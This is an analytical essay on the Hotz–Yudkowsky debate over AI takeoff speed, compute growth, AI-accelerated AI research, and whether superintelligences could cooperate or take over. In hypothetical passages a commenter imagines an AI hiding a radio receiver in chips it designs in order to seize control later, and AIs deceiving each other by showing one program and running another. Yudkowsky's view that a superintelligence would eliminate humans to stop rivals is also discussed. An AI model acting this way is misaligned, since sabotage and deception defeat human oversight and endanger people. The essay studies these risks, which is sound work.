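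This is correct at any speed, since some system has to be the first that could win. How much people learn beforehand depends on how closely earlier systems resemble that one, which depends on speed. Suppose a company trains a new AI every year. With two-year doubling, each system is about 1.4 times as capable as the one before, and researchers can study about twenty of them on the way to a thousandfold gap. With six-month doubling, each is four times as capable, and researchers can study five. With daily doubling, the whole takeoff happens between one system and the next.

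Even if an AI is similar in ability to its predecessor, safeguards that worked on the predecessor may fail on it. A commenter quotes a passage from the book about how companies trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. If changing the language can defeat a safeguard, an AI 1.4 times as capable as its predecessor might defeat one too. An AI that behaves well because it can't yet win also provides little evidence about how a slightly stronger one will behave.

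Collier answered that many safeguards have worked, so past failures call for great care but don't prove that the next safeguard must fail. She also doubted that there is a single level of ability at which AI becomes able to take over the world. She saw a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity. The biological engineering in many takeover stories, for instance, might need a long series of real experiments. The outcome in that range would depend on how people responded.

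In the end, she held that the book's case might be plausible without a discontinuity, but that it wasn't certain. That seems right. Gradual progress would give people practice, but neither side has shown how well that practice would prepare them for an AI that could defeat them.

### When speed is a crux

Speed is a crux if a slower takeoff would probably change the outcome. For that to happen, people would have to notice the danger, act on it, and either fix the problem or keep dangerous AI switched off until they can. Speed is a crux for someone who thinks people would do all this if they had time, but not for someone who thinks that alignment will fail at any realistic pace or that nobody will act on the warnings.

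Most people's views probably lie somewhere between these. Suppose a slow takeoff gives people an even chance of noticing the problem, an even chance of acting if they notice, and an even chance of fixing it if they act. Their chance of survival is then one in eight. That refutes the claim that everyone will certainly die, but few people would find it reassuring. If each chance is 90 per cent, they survive about 73 per cent of the time. Hotz's optimism needed figures more like these, but he spent much of the debate arguing about speed, when Yudkowsky mainly doubted that people would use the time well.

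The listener who took the timestamped notes thought that Hotz was trying to break Yudkowsky's chain of reasoning wherever he could, and that Yudkowsky's argument usually didn't depend on the steps he attacked. This is fair in the case of foom if the question is whether a large capability gap would be fatal. But *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* also makes a fair complaint that the two men passed over a real disagreement about foom, because whether foom happens affects whether people could respond in time.

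Speed also matters to Yudkowsky's demand for an immediate halt, because he has to explain why governments shouldn't wait for clearer signs of danger. MIRI says waiting is probably not survivable, partly because AI is developing so fast and partly because nobody can predict the point of no return. If Hotz could show that takeoff would be slow and visible, he would weaken the case for halting now instead of in ten years, even if Yudkowsky were right that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

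## Does Hotz's case for slow growth hold up?

Hotz gave figures for his slow takeoff in his blog post of 16 August 2023. He estimated the world's computing power reasonably well but greatly underestimated how fast it was growing. Correcting the growth rate could shorten his timetable from most of a lifetime to little more than a decade.

### The estimate

Hotz compared the computing power of all the machines in the world with that of all human brains. He measured both in zettaflops, and one zettaflop is 10²¹ operations a second. He put the machines at 2 zettaflops and the people at 160,000, which works out at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for each of eight billion brains. To catch up, machines would have to grow 80,000-fold:

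log₂(160,000 / 2) ≈ 16.3 doublings

Hotz thought industry was adding about 0.5 zettaflops a year, and concluded that the total doubles every four years. He didn't work out a date, but sixteen doublings at four years each take about 65 years, so machines would match humanity around 2088.

Hotz's four-year doubling time is slightly too long. Adding 0.5 a year to a stock of 2 doubles it in four years only if production stays flat, but Hotz assumed that production would rise in proportion to the stock. A stock that grows by 25 per cent a year doubles in 3.1 years, which shortens the time to parity to about 51 years. If production stayed flat, parity would take 320,000 years. The time to parity therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly production grows, and Hotz assumed a growth rate without checking it against past growth.

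His figures also don't produce the economy he hoped for, which doubles every two years. He noted that the human population took about 35 years to double at its fastest, so machines were reproducing about ten times faster. He then seems to have applied the same factor of ten to the world economy, whose doubling time he put at 23 years. But if machines double every four years, an economy run entirely by machines would also double every four years. Growth would reach even that rate only well after parity, because at parity people would still supply half of the total, and a 19 per cent rise in machine computing would raise the total by less than 10 per cent.

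### Measured growth

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many AI chips companies have sold each quarter since early 2022. It converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Sales from then through June 2023 total about 644,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.3 zettaflops. This leaves out older chips, several manufacturers and all ordinary computers and phones, so Hotz's figure of 2 zettaflops was roughly right and may have been low. His production figure was also fair, since companies sold about 1 zettaflop of AI chips in the twelve months to June 2023, or about half that in the 16-bit operations then common in AI training.

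But sales were rising steeply. In the second half of 2023, companies sold about 927,000 H100-equivalents, more than in the previous eighteen months combined. The stock that Epoch AI counts more than doubled in those six months, whereas Hotz expected a doubling to take four years. Some of this growth was a surge after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch finds that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, perhaps with further slowing.

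Longer records give similar rates. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, so this growth was well under way when Hotz wrote. The most powerful AI supercomputers doubled in performance about every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table repeats Hotz's calculation at each rate, starting from his 2 zettaflops in August 2023.

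| Growth rate used | Doubling time | Years to parity | Date of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz's four-year doubling | 4 years | 65 | 2088 |
| Steady 25 per cent a year | 3.1 years | 51 | 2074 |
| Nvidia's total since 2019 | 10 months | 14 | 2037 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 9 months | 12 | 2035 |
| World stock of AI chips since 2022 | 7 months | 9 | 2033 |

Growth in the leading supercomputers is the weakest guide to Hotz's question, because it doesn't measure growth in the world's total computing power. A company can build a record-breaking machine by gathering more of the existing chips in one place. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but that growth reflects the concentration of chips as well as their production.

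Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, or about 30 zettaflops. At Hotz's rate, all the machines in the world would have had about 3 zettaflops by then. Reaching parity from 30 zettaflops would take about twelve doublings. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that pace, twelve doublings would take nine years and end around 2035.

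The total is rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that it relies on specifications that real chips may not meet, and that it includes chips companies have received but not yet switched on. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, though, even large errors change the date of parity by only a few years. A true total a third as large would delay parity by little more than a year. Some listeners thought Hotz's figure for the brain was at least ten times too high, and a tenfold error there would move parity by two and a half years, compared with thirteen at his growth rate.

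A more serious doubt, which helps Hotz, is whether the growth can last. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that each year through 2027 chips will get about 1.35 times better and factories will make 1.65 times as many. If both trends continued, the twelve doublings would take nearly eleven years, and factories would by then make about 200 times as many chips as now. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If spending rose in step with production, it would reach about $200 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces today. So the measured rates can't last until parity unless chips become much cheaper or the economy starts to grow very fast.

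A fair correction of Hotz's calculation would therefore put parity in the mid-2030s at the earliest, and later if money or electricity runs short. That is consistent with his forecast in the debate that there would be no superintelligence within ten years, but it conflicts with his picture of the economy. He assumed that a machine economy grows as fast as its computing power. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the economy would double every nine months, which is between the rates he called "awesome" and "scary". The assumption is doubtful, since factories, mines and farms don't multiply just because chips do, but he needed it for his optimistic conclusion.

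### What the estimate leaves out

Foom requires only enough machines to do AI research much faster than people can, not enough to match all of humanity. By Hotz's own figure for the brain, the 2 zettaflops of 2023 already equalled 100,000 people, far more than do AI research at any company. The largest data centre of June 2025, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equalled about 30,000 people. So a lack of software that could turn those operations into research, rather than a lack of raw computing power, stopped AI from taking over AI research in 2023, and Hotz's estimate has no term for software.

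Software has been improving about as fast as hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress, measured by how much less computing power a model needs in training to reach a given ability. One estimate is that the requirement falls to a third each year. Others range from a 1.5-fold yearly improvement for small models to a tenfold one when every stage of training is included. If software improves threefold a year while computing power grows 2.5-fold, the combined effect grows 7.5-fold a year, and sixteen doublings take less than six years. This calculation doesn't predict when parity will arrive, because a model that needs less computing power to train doesn't necessarily need less to run. But a forecast based on chips alone could leave out half of the growth.

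The totals also don't measure how fast each mind thinks. The same 160,000 zettaflops could run eight billion minds at human speed or 800,000 at the 10,000-fold speed that MIRI imagined. For people trying to respond to what those minds do, the speed of each mind matters more than the total computing power.

Hotz did consider how well many minds combine. According to the timestamped notes, he said at 32:30 that people together have much more computing power than computers do. Yudkowsky agreed but called the comparison misleading, because people pool their abilities badly. In the post, Hotz wrote that it wasn't clear whether machines or people work together better and told readers to "consider that a wash". He gave no argument for treating them as equal. Copies of one AI can share what they know more easily than people can, but they may also make the same mistakes.

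Hotz and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. Hotz thought that the brain was close to the limit and that silicon chips, at ten to 10,000 times the limit, would reach it soon. According to the notes, Yudkowsky thought the brain used about a million times the minimum. Hotz's own figures support Yudkowsky. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second it uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, which is over 300,000 times the minimum for a single bit. One operation may erase dozens of bits, but even then the brain would use several thousand times the minimum.

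Whether energy will slow growth depends on how much more efficient chips can become. Enough H100s to match humanity, at 700 watts each, would draw about 57 terawatts, and about twice that with the rest of the data centre. The world generates roughly 3.5 terawatts of electricity. If chips can improve only tenfold, matching humanity would take about three times the world's present supply, and energy would seriously slow growth. If they can improve 10,000-fold, it would take about 0.3 per cent of that supply. Hotz gave both ends of this range, so we can't tell from his view of the limit whether growth will be slow.

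### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important factor the estimate leaves out is AI that does AI research. When Hotz denied in 2023 that self-improvement could run away on a server farm, there was little evidence either way. There is now a good deal more, though much of it comes from one company.

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when three quantities multiply to more than one:

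1. How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort.
2. How much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if one extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

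They compare this threshold with Anthropic's recent experience. Its Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent a point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. It would need more than 1 to run away. If the loop is treated as a chain reaction, as Hotz's word "critical" suggests, each improvement leads to another a little over half as large, and the total is about 2.3 times the first.

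This result favours Hotz, but changing a single input can reverse it. The authors think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and if the true gain was twofold, the return is only about 4 per cent a point. On the other hand, one estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, below Anthropic's 9 per cent. The authors also think the return is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

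Their list of possible bottlenecks gives Hotz better arguments than he made in the debate. AI may think of new algorithms faster than a company can test them, and OpenAI already used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on work other than final training runs. Some new algorithms help only in larger models, so their benefits might end if a company stopped adding chips. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two stages of training use equal amounts of computing power and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. In a note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and assesses their risks, two of the authors wrote that the evidence for these bottlenecks wasn't overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration" (METR (2026)).

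Anthropic has published several signs that AI is taking over parts of its research. *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress from chatbots that produced short snippets of code to agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues add that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time.

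None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. Programmers can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much, especially if the slow part is waiting for experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models could yet fit two years of progress into one.

Anthropic then invited METR to check, and METR's findings fit Hotz's case less well. METR spent eleven weeks with confidential data, interviews and results from unreleased models, and published on 5 November. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster on benchmarks since October 2025 than before, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck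 that would slow progress over the next year. It also said that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

The estimate is uncertain. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's range for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent from the public version. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, though METR didn't think any of these could explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't check that judgement. But Anthropic's position has moved. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, where the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold of a doubled pace due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation,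 thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

If METR is right, the research itself must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI helps with research but doesn't directly supply more chips or data. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so compute accounts for more than half of the total growth. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast with compute growth unchanged, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before.

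### Hotz's two claims in the light of this

METR's finding counts against Hotz's forecast of no superintelligence by August 2033. When METR published, less than seven years of his ten-year forecast remained. If Anthropic merely keeps its present pace, it will make about as much progress in those years as it would have made in thirteen at its old pace. Others expect much faster change. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the AI 2027 team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher is most likely to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that Anthropic's acceleration is several months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario.

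Hotz could still be right about 2033. METR measured performance on benchmarks, which favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and nobody knows how many more points on such tests would amount to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may accelerate in programming and mathematics well before it does in work that is harder to score. An AI that improves training code very quickly might still be poor at long projects in the physical world.

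Hotz's denial of runaway improvement has held up better. According to Rodriguez, the line for Anthropic's progress on METR's chart became about twice as steep in October 2025. That is a single change of slope, whereas foom requires the line to keep getting steeper. Cotra writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether it will compound.

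A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, either. In the model, a loop with a strength of 0.8 would multiply other improvements fivefold and still not run away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a separate model in which rapid progress can happen without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone can see progress accelerate. This complicates Hotz's plan to watch AI's growth and shut it down at the right moment, since the most important change might not be visible when it happens.

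No one has tested Hotz's opening claim either, which was about what AI could do with the computers already in place. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period METR studied, although METR didn't think this explained the faster pace. To find out whether AI self-improvement would run away on a fixed set of chips, a company would have to stop adding chips while its AI continued the research.

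## What did the rest of the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate depend on?

About a fifth of the debate was about speed, self-improvement or dates. Hotz and Yudkowsky spent much of the rest on whether superintelligences would cooperate with one another, what they could do to people, and why they would do it. Knowing how fast AI will improve would change some of the answers to those questions but wouldn't settle any of them.

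### Counting the minutes

The timestamps in *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate* allow a rough count of the time spent on takeoff speed. The count assumes that each passage lasts until the next timestamp and that the debate runs for 90 minutes from 4:00. It includes discussion of dates because Hotz moved so freely between dates and speed.

The stretches from 4:00 to 9:00, 11:00 to 16:00 and 43:00 to 46:00 are mainly about these subjects and total 13 minutes. Three more passages mix speed with other subjects. From 34:00 Hotz and Yudkowsky discussed AIs that rewrite their own code, from 40:00 they compared people with language models before returning to foom, and from 1:18:45 they argued about Dyson spheres and self-replication. The mixed passages last about 12 minutes, and the notes don't show how much of that time was about speed. Counting half of it brings the total to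 about 19 minutes.

| What counts | Minutes | Share of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Passages mainly about speed, self-improvement or dates | 13 | 14% |
| The same, plus half of the mixed passages | 19 | 21% |
| The same, plus all of the mixed passages | 25 | 28% |
| Every passage in which the subject came up at all | 36 | 40% |

The last figure is much too high because it includes all the closing statements. A word-for-word transcript might change the other figures by several minutes. The six minutes from 34:00 are especially doubtful because the notes record only one short exchange in that stretch.

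Hotz and Yudkowsky spent very little time on foom itself. They spent two of the 13 minutes on Hotz's opening claim and Yudkowsky's reply, two on how fast an economy can safely grow, and most of the other nine on when dangerous AI would arrive.

### Moons and suns

From 17:30 Hotz spent about nine minutes arguing that people are more formidable than a single brain suggests. He said a person with a computer is far more capable than a person without one, and that companies and governments are already superintelligences. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of the ability still came from the person, and said outsiders can often point out a government's or a company's mistakes. Hotz replied that companies do things no individual could do alone, which is true but shows only that many people can get more done than one.

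Hotz and Yudkowsky used chess as a test case. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat a team of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Hotz thought the team would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of people, however long they practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. Chess suits his argument unusually well because a chess team can contribute only thought, while in a real conflict people would also start out with power stations, factories and armies.

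At 26:30 Yudkowsky summed up his view by comparing people to planets. In his comparison, some AIs will be moons that can help the planets, but others will be suns that work together against them, and no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. The comparison combines the claim that the most capable AIs will be far ahead of any AI that helps people with the claim that those most capable AIs will all be on the same side.

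The first claim depends heavily on speed. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI ability doubles every two years, its system is 9 per cent more capable than the rival's, but if ability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. For a three-month lead to produce a 700-fold advantage, ability would have to double about every ten days. Using Yudkowsky's own terms, Miessler compared people who have enough time to build AIs that will fight for them to a planet against a sun, and people who don't to an ant colony against one. He expected people to lose in both cases, but if their AIs were nearly as capable as the one they were fighting, they would have a much better chance than he allowed.

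So a slow takeoff would give people stronger allies, if those allies were loyal. Another listener suggested that people could turn earlier versions of an escaped AI against it, since anyone who builds a superintelligence will have built slightly weaker ones first. A commenter replied that an AI asked to design chips for that fight could hide a radio receiver in them and take control later. That objection is about alignment, so neither faster nor slower progress answers it.

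Hotz attacked the second claim. At 28:00 he pointed out that people fight wars against each other, and asked why the sides should be humans and machines. Two superintelligences with different goals have the same reasons to fight or make a deal whether they took a week or thirty years to build, so takeoff speed matters here only if it affects whether there is more than one. If takeoff is so fast that the first superintelligence can stop anyone from building a second, it has nobody to unite with and Hotz's reply doesn't help.

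A commenter under the timestamped notes had a different reason to doubt that there would be several AIs. This person thought that AIs with no attachment to a separate self would simply merge. Someone else asked whether they would merge even if they had nothing in common. They might, if each expected to get more of what it wanted from a joint successor than from a war, but each would have to trust the other to build the successor they had agreed on. Hotz rested his case on a very similar problem.

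### Could superintelligences trust each other?

By the same counting rule, Hotz and Yudkowsky spent 13½ minutes on unity and cooperation among AIs, about as long as on the passages mainly about speed. Hotz argued that superintelligences couldn't cooperate because they would face a prisoner's dilemma.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Hotz gave the payoffs only in words. The numbers below are a common illustration, and higher is better.

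| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. For two AIs, cooperating might mean keeping a truce and defecting might mean a surprise attack. The game is one-shot if they play only once, which means neither can punish the other afterwards.

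Yudkowsky thought superintelligences would solve this problem. He had said at about 46:50 that sufficiently smart beings never fight unless the fight ends in extermination, because otherwise they would foresee the outcome and agree to skip the fight. When Hotz pressed him at 1:24:00, he said they would be highly motivated to solve the problem and smart enough to do it. That was more a statement of confidence than an argument, and he doesn't seem to have mentioned that researchers at his own institute had published a partial solution.

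Hotz brought it up himself the next day, writing that MIRI had shown that cooperation is possible for "modal agents". These programs can read each other's source code before acting, and they decide what to do based on what they can prove about each other.

In the simplest version of the idea, which needs no proofs, a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies will cooperate, and neither owner can gain by secretly substituting a program that defects, because the other copy would detect the difference and defect too. But even the smallest change to the code ends the cooperation, including a change that doesn't affect how the program behaves.

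A more flexible program, which researchers call FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. When two FairBots meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. This follows from their code, so by Löb's theorem such a proof must exist, and both programs find it and cooperate.

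FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate. This makes FairBot hard to exploit, even though the players meet only once. The original argument allows unlimited time to search for proofs, but a commenter under the timestamped notes pointed to a later paper, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which covers programs with limited time.

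### Hotz's objections

Hotz objected that the problem is clearly not solvable for programs in general, and said he couldn't see how practical AIs would ever prove such things about each other. He also said that the last thing he would do in a negotiation is hand over his source code. He was "99% sure" that two complex systems with limited time could not cooperate.

He was right about programs in general, since no method can work out what every possible program will do. But two AIs that want a deal only need a method that works on the two of them, and they can make themselves easier to check. Programmers already write some critical software in a restricted style so that they can prove it won't crash.

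Hotz's better point was that companies were building AIs from large neural networks. Nobody knows how to prove much about how such a network will behave, and a superintelligence might not be able to either. The same commenter suggested that each AI could send a simple, readable program to negotiate for it. The negotiators would read one another's code, so the AIs wouldn't have to prove anything about each other and could stay as inscrutable as before. The commenter compared the negotiators to a company's formal bylaws. The proposal also meets most of the objection about secrecy, since an AI would reveal only its negotiator.

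The remaining problem is enforcement. An AI could send an honest negotiator, accept the deal, and break it the following week. It could also show the other side one program and run another, which programmers call the problem of trusting trust. A different commenter thought this was the crux and doubted that it had a practical solution.

There are partial solutions. A phone can already contain a separate chip that certifies what software the phone is running, and AIs might build similar hardware. Another proposal relies on timing. One AI writes a program that takes ten seconds to unpack on a particular chip and at least twenty in any simulation of that chip. If the other AI sends back the right answer after ten and a half seconds, it has almost certainly run the program on the actual chip. But both methods require each AI to know what hardware the other has, and the AIs in Hotz's scenario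 would be enemies with strong reasons to hide it.

Neither man proved his case. The published result shows that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is possible in principle, but Hotz's doubts about practice are serious. A commenter noted that a program that played at random won a 2013 tournament of this kind, even though some entrants had tried to use FairBot and similar programs, but many of the entries had faults. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* sensibly points out that nobody has superhuman knowledge of which problems are unsolvable. That alone makes 99 per cent seem too high.

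### Does speed matter to cooperation?

The logic of a single prisoner's dilemma is the same at any speed. But takeoff speed affects whether AIs would play it only once.

Suppose two AIs expect to deal with each other repeatedly, and each will cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. With the payoffs above, an AI that defects gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. It has nothing to gain overall by defecting if the chance of another round is always at least a half. The AIs can cooperate this way without reading each other's code. AIs of similar ability that trade, compete and watch one another for decades would be in roughly this position, unless one of them saw a chance to win outright.

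This is awkward for Hotz. He needed several comparable AIs if they were to hold each other in check, and a slow takeoff makes that more likely. But it also gives them years to build the trust that he said they could never have. In a fast takeoff, the first decisive attack might well be the last round, which fits his claim about defection, but then there may be only one AI left.

His other argument about cooperation, at 1:22:00, was that if superintelligences can cooperate, somebody must have solved alignment. The note-taker didn't accept this, and it doesn't follow, because two countries can verify a treaty without wanting the same things. A solution discovered by AIs also might not be useful to people.

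Hotz then asked whether people would be safe if alignment turned out to be unsolvable for anyone. Yudkowsky said that this would be a very strange universe and that they didn't live in it. The question deserved more attention because it bears on foom. An AI that can't make its successor share its goals has a good reason not to build one, just as people do, so if alignment were impossible, a sufficiently prudent AI might refuse to take part in recursive self-improvement. That would offer little protection if less prudent AIs, or the companies that own them, carried on.

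Even if Hotz was right that superintelligences would never learn to trust each other, that wouldn't make any of them friendly to people, as the same viewer observes. An AI might also be much better than people at making deals, even if it couldn't guarantee them. According to the second listener, Hotz himself described factions of AIs that join together, defeat a rival and divide up its resources, which means they cooperate at least until the war ends. If AIs would do that to each other, people would be an obvious first target, and it would be little comfort if the winners later fought over what they had taken.

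At 1:27:00 Patel asked why any of this would save humanity. The answers were that nature still exists even though people are more powerful than animals, and that AIs might like to have people around. These may be reasons for hope, but neither has anything to do with the prisoner's dilemma. Hotz ended the debate by describing a future in which AIs fight AIs while humans fight humans, and he seemed content with it, although people would have to live where the AIs were fighting.

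### Is designing nanobots too hard?

Yudkowsky didn't need nanobots for his argument, but he was serious about them, and held up a copy of Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* during the debate. Hotz said that finding a working design was a hard search problem. For several minutes, Yudkowsky kept asking why and Hotz kept answering that you can't do it.

Hotz's comparison with cracking AES encryption shows what a truly hard search looks like. The shortest AES key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine with all the computing power Hotz credited to humanity, testing one key per operation, would need about 67,000 years to try them all. Being clever hardly helps, because testing a key that is almost right doesn't reveal that it is close.

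Engineers don't usually face searches like that, because a design that is almost right often almost works, and they can test its parts separately and build on whatever succeeds. Proteins are a better comparison than encryption keys. A typical protein could in principle fold into an astronomical number of shapes, yet AlphaFold predicts the right one for a great many proteins without trying them all. But AlphaFold learned from examples, and there are no examples of working diamond nanobots. Hotz had better reason to doubt that an AI could get such a machine right at the first attempt than to say that it could never get it right.

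Knowing the takeoff speed would help us rather little in judging whether an AI could build nanobots. A slow takeoff is compatible with nanobots that arrive in 2080, and an AI could foom by improving software without ever learning to build a molecular machine. The difficulty of designing nanobots is better evidence about takeoff speed. If most searches for better designs are as hard as Hotz believed, the search for better AI is probably hard too, and each improvement will take longer to find than the last. If a weapon needs more physical experiments, people also have more time to notice somebody performing them.

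Hotz next said, at 1:07:00, that Covid hadn't killed everyone and that it would be hard to do so with an engineered disease. Yudkowsky agreed that killing literally every person that way would be difficult, and said he preferred not to explain how he would do it. Hotz said that humanity had been through worse. Yudkowsky asked whether it had fended off waves of alien invasions, and Hotz objected that this wasn't fair.

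The viewer complains in the commentary that Hotz and Yudkowsky both accepted that people can't predict what something much smarter than them will do, then argued at length about what it would do. Yudkowsky had an answer in principle, which was that a weak player can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can predict that it will win. That answer doesn't depend on nanobots or on how fast the program became strong, but it does assume that the real world is enough like a chessboard for the stronger player to have a winning move.

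### Would an AI leave people alone?

Yudkowsky has long warned that an AI needn't hate people to kill them, because they are made of atoms it can use for something else. At 30:00 Hotz answered that he would fight back, with other people and AIs on his side, and that an AI would go for atoms that were easier to take, such as Jupiter's.

If the warning is that an AI would use human bodies as material, Hotz is right. All living people together make up less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass, and the Earth is much smaller than Jupiter. But people also need the Earth's surface, air and sunlight. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could freeze everyone without using any of their atoms. Hotz therefore also has to assume that the AI would take care not to damage what people live on.

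Speed here mainly affects how long people have. The AIs have no reason to stop when they reach the Earth, whether they take a thousand years or sixty to use up the rest of the solar system.

Yudkowsky also gave a motive unrelated to raw materials. At 46:00 he said a superintelligence's first move would be to get rid of people, because they could build another superintelligence to compete with it. It might only need to take away their chips and factories. This motive lasts as long as people can build a rival. A slow takeoff could even strengthen it, because an AI that improves slowly is at risk of being overtaken for longer, although it would also be less able to prevent that.

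Hotz said his actual fear was that AIs would give people everything they had ever wanted, which left Yudkowsky briefly speechless. That fear is reasonable only for someone who already believes that AIs will do roughly what people ask.

### The cruxes Hotz named

Hotz named three different cruxes in two days. He had prepared to argue about foom. At 1:24:00 in the debate, he said cooperation among AIs was the whole crux and was delighted they had got to it. In his post the next day, he suggested the crux was really whether AIs will look like formal systems or like inscrutable weight matrices. The podcast's note on the episode, in Chartable's listing for 17 August 2023, mentioned a possible second round focused on the cruxes they had begun to identify.

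The second crux depends on the third. AIs may be able to prove that they will keep their promises if they are formal systems, but probably not if they are huge tables of numbers. Hotz expected them to remain tables of numbers more or less for ever and thought this was a good thing. Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea that superintelligences would be inscrutable matrices at 50:00, though he allowed that anything might look like one to a human.

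Hotz seems not to have noticed how much this would weaken his case. If another superintelligence can't read an AI, people can't either. That would make it harder to tell when to shut AI down, and harder to solve alignment in the meantime. Inscrutability might not slow self-improvement much, because an AI can find a better way to train its successor without understanding the numbers that the training produces, just as companies already improve their models without understanding them.

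Probably none of the three was a crux for Hotz by itself. He had at least two separate reasons to feel safe. He thought that AI would improve slowly and that AIs would be too busy betraying each other to unite against people. If he thought either reason was enough, talking him out of one wouldn't have changed his conclusion. Whether AIs would cooperate wasn't a crux for Yudkowsky either, though he argued at length that they would. His argument required only one superintelligence that was far more capable than people and didn't care about them, and it wouldn't have to cooperate with anybody.

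## What had Verdon said about foom before he met Leahy?

Verdon doubted foom, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from one short answer in a December 2023 interview, about two months before his debate with Leahy came out. He didn't say there that foom was impossible, or that he would welcome it. Someone who thinks foom is unlikely may still want precautions against it, unlike someone who thinks it is impossible or finds it acceptable however likely it is.

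### The debate with Shapira

Verdon debated the critic Liron Shapira on X in September 2023, a month after Hotz debated Yudkowsky. Shapira gives this date on *Doom Debates*, the show he started nine months after his debate with Verdon. He says it was their only debate.

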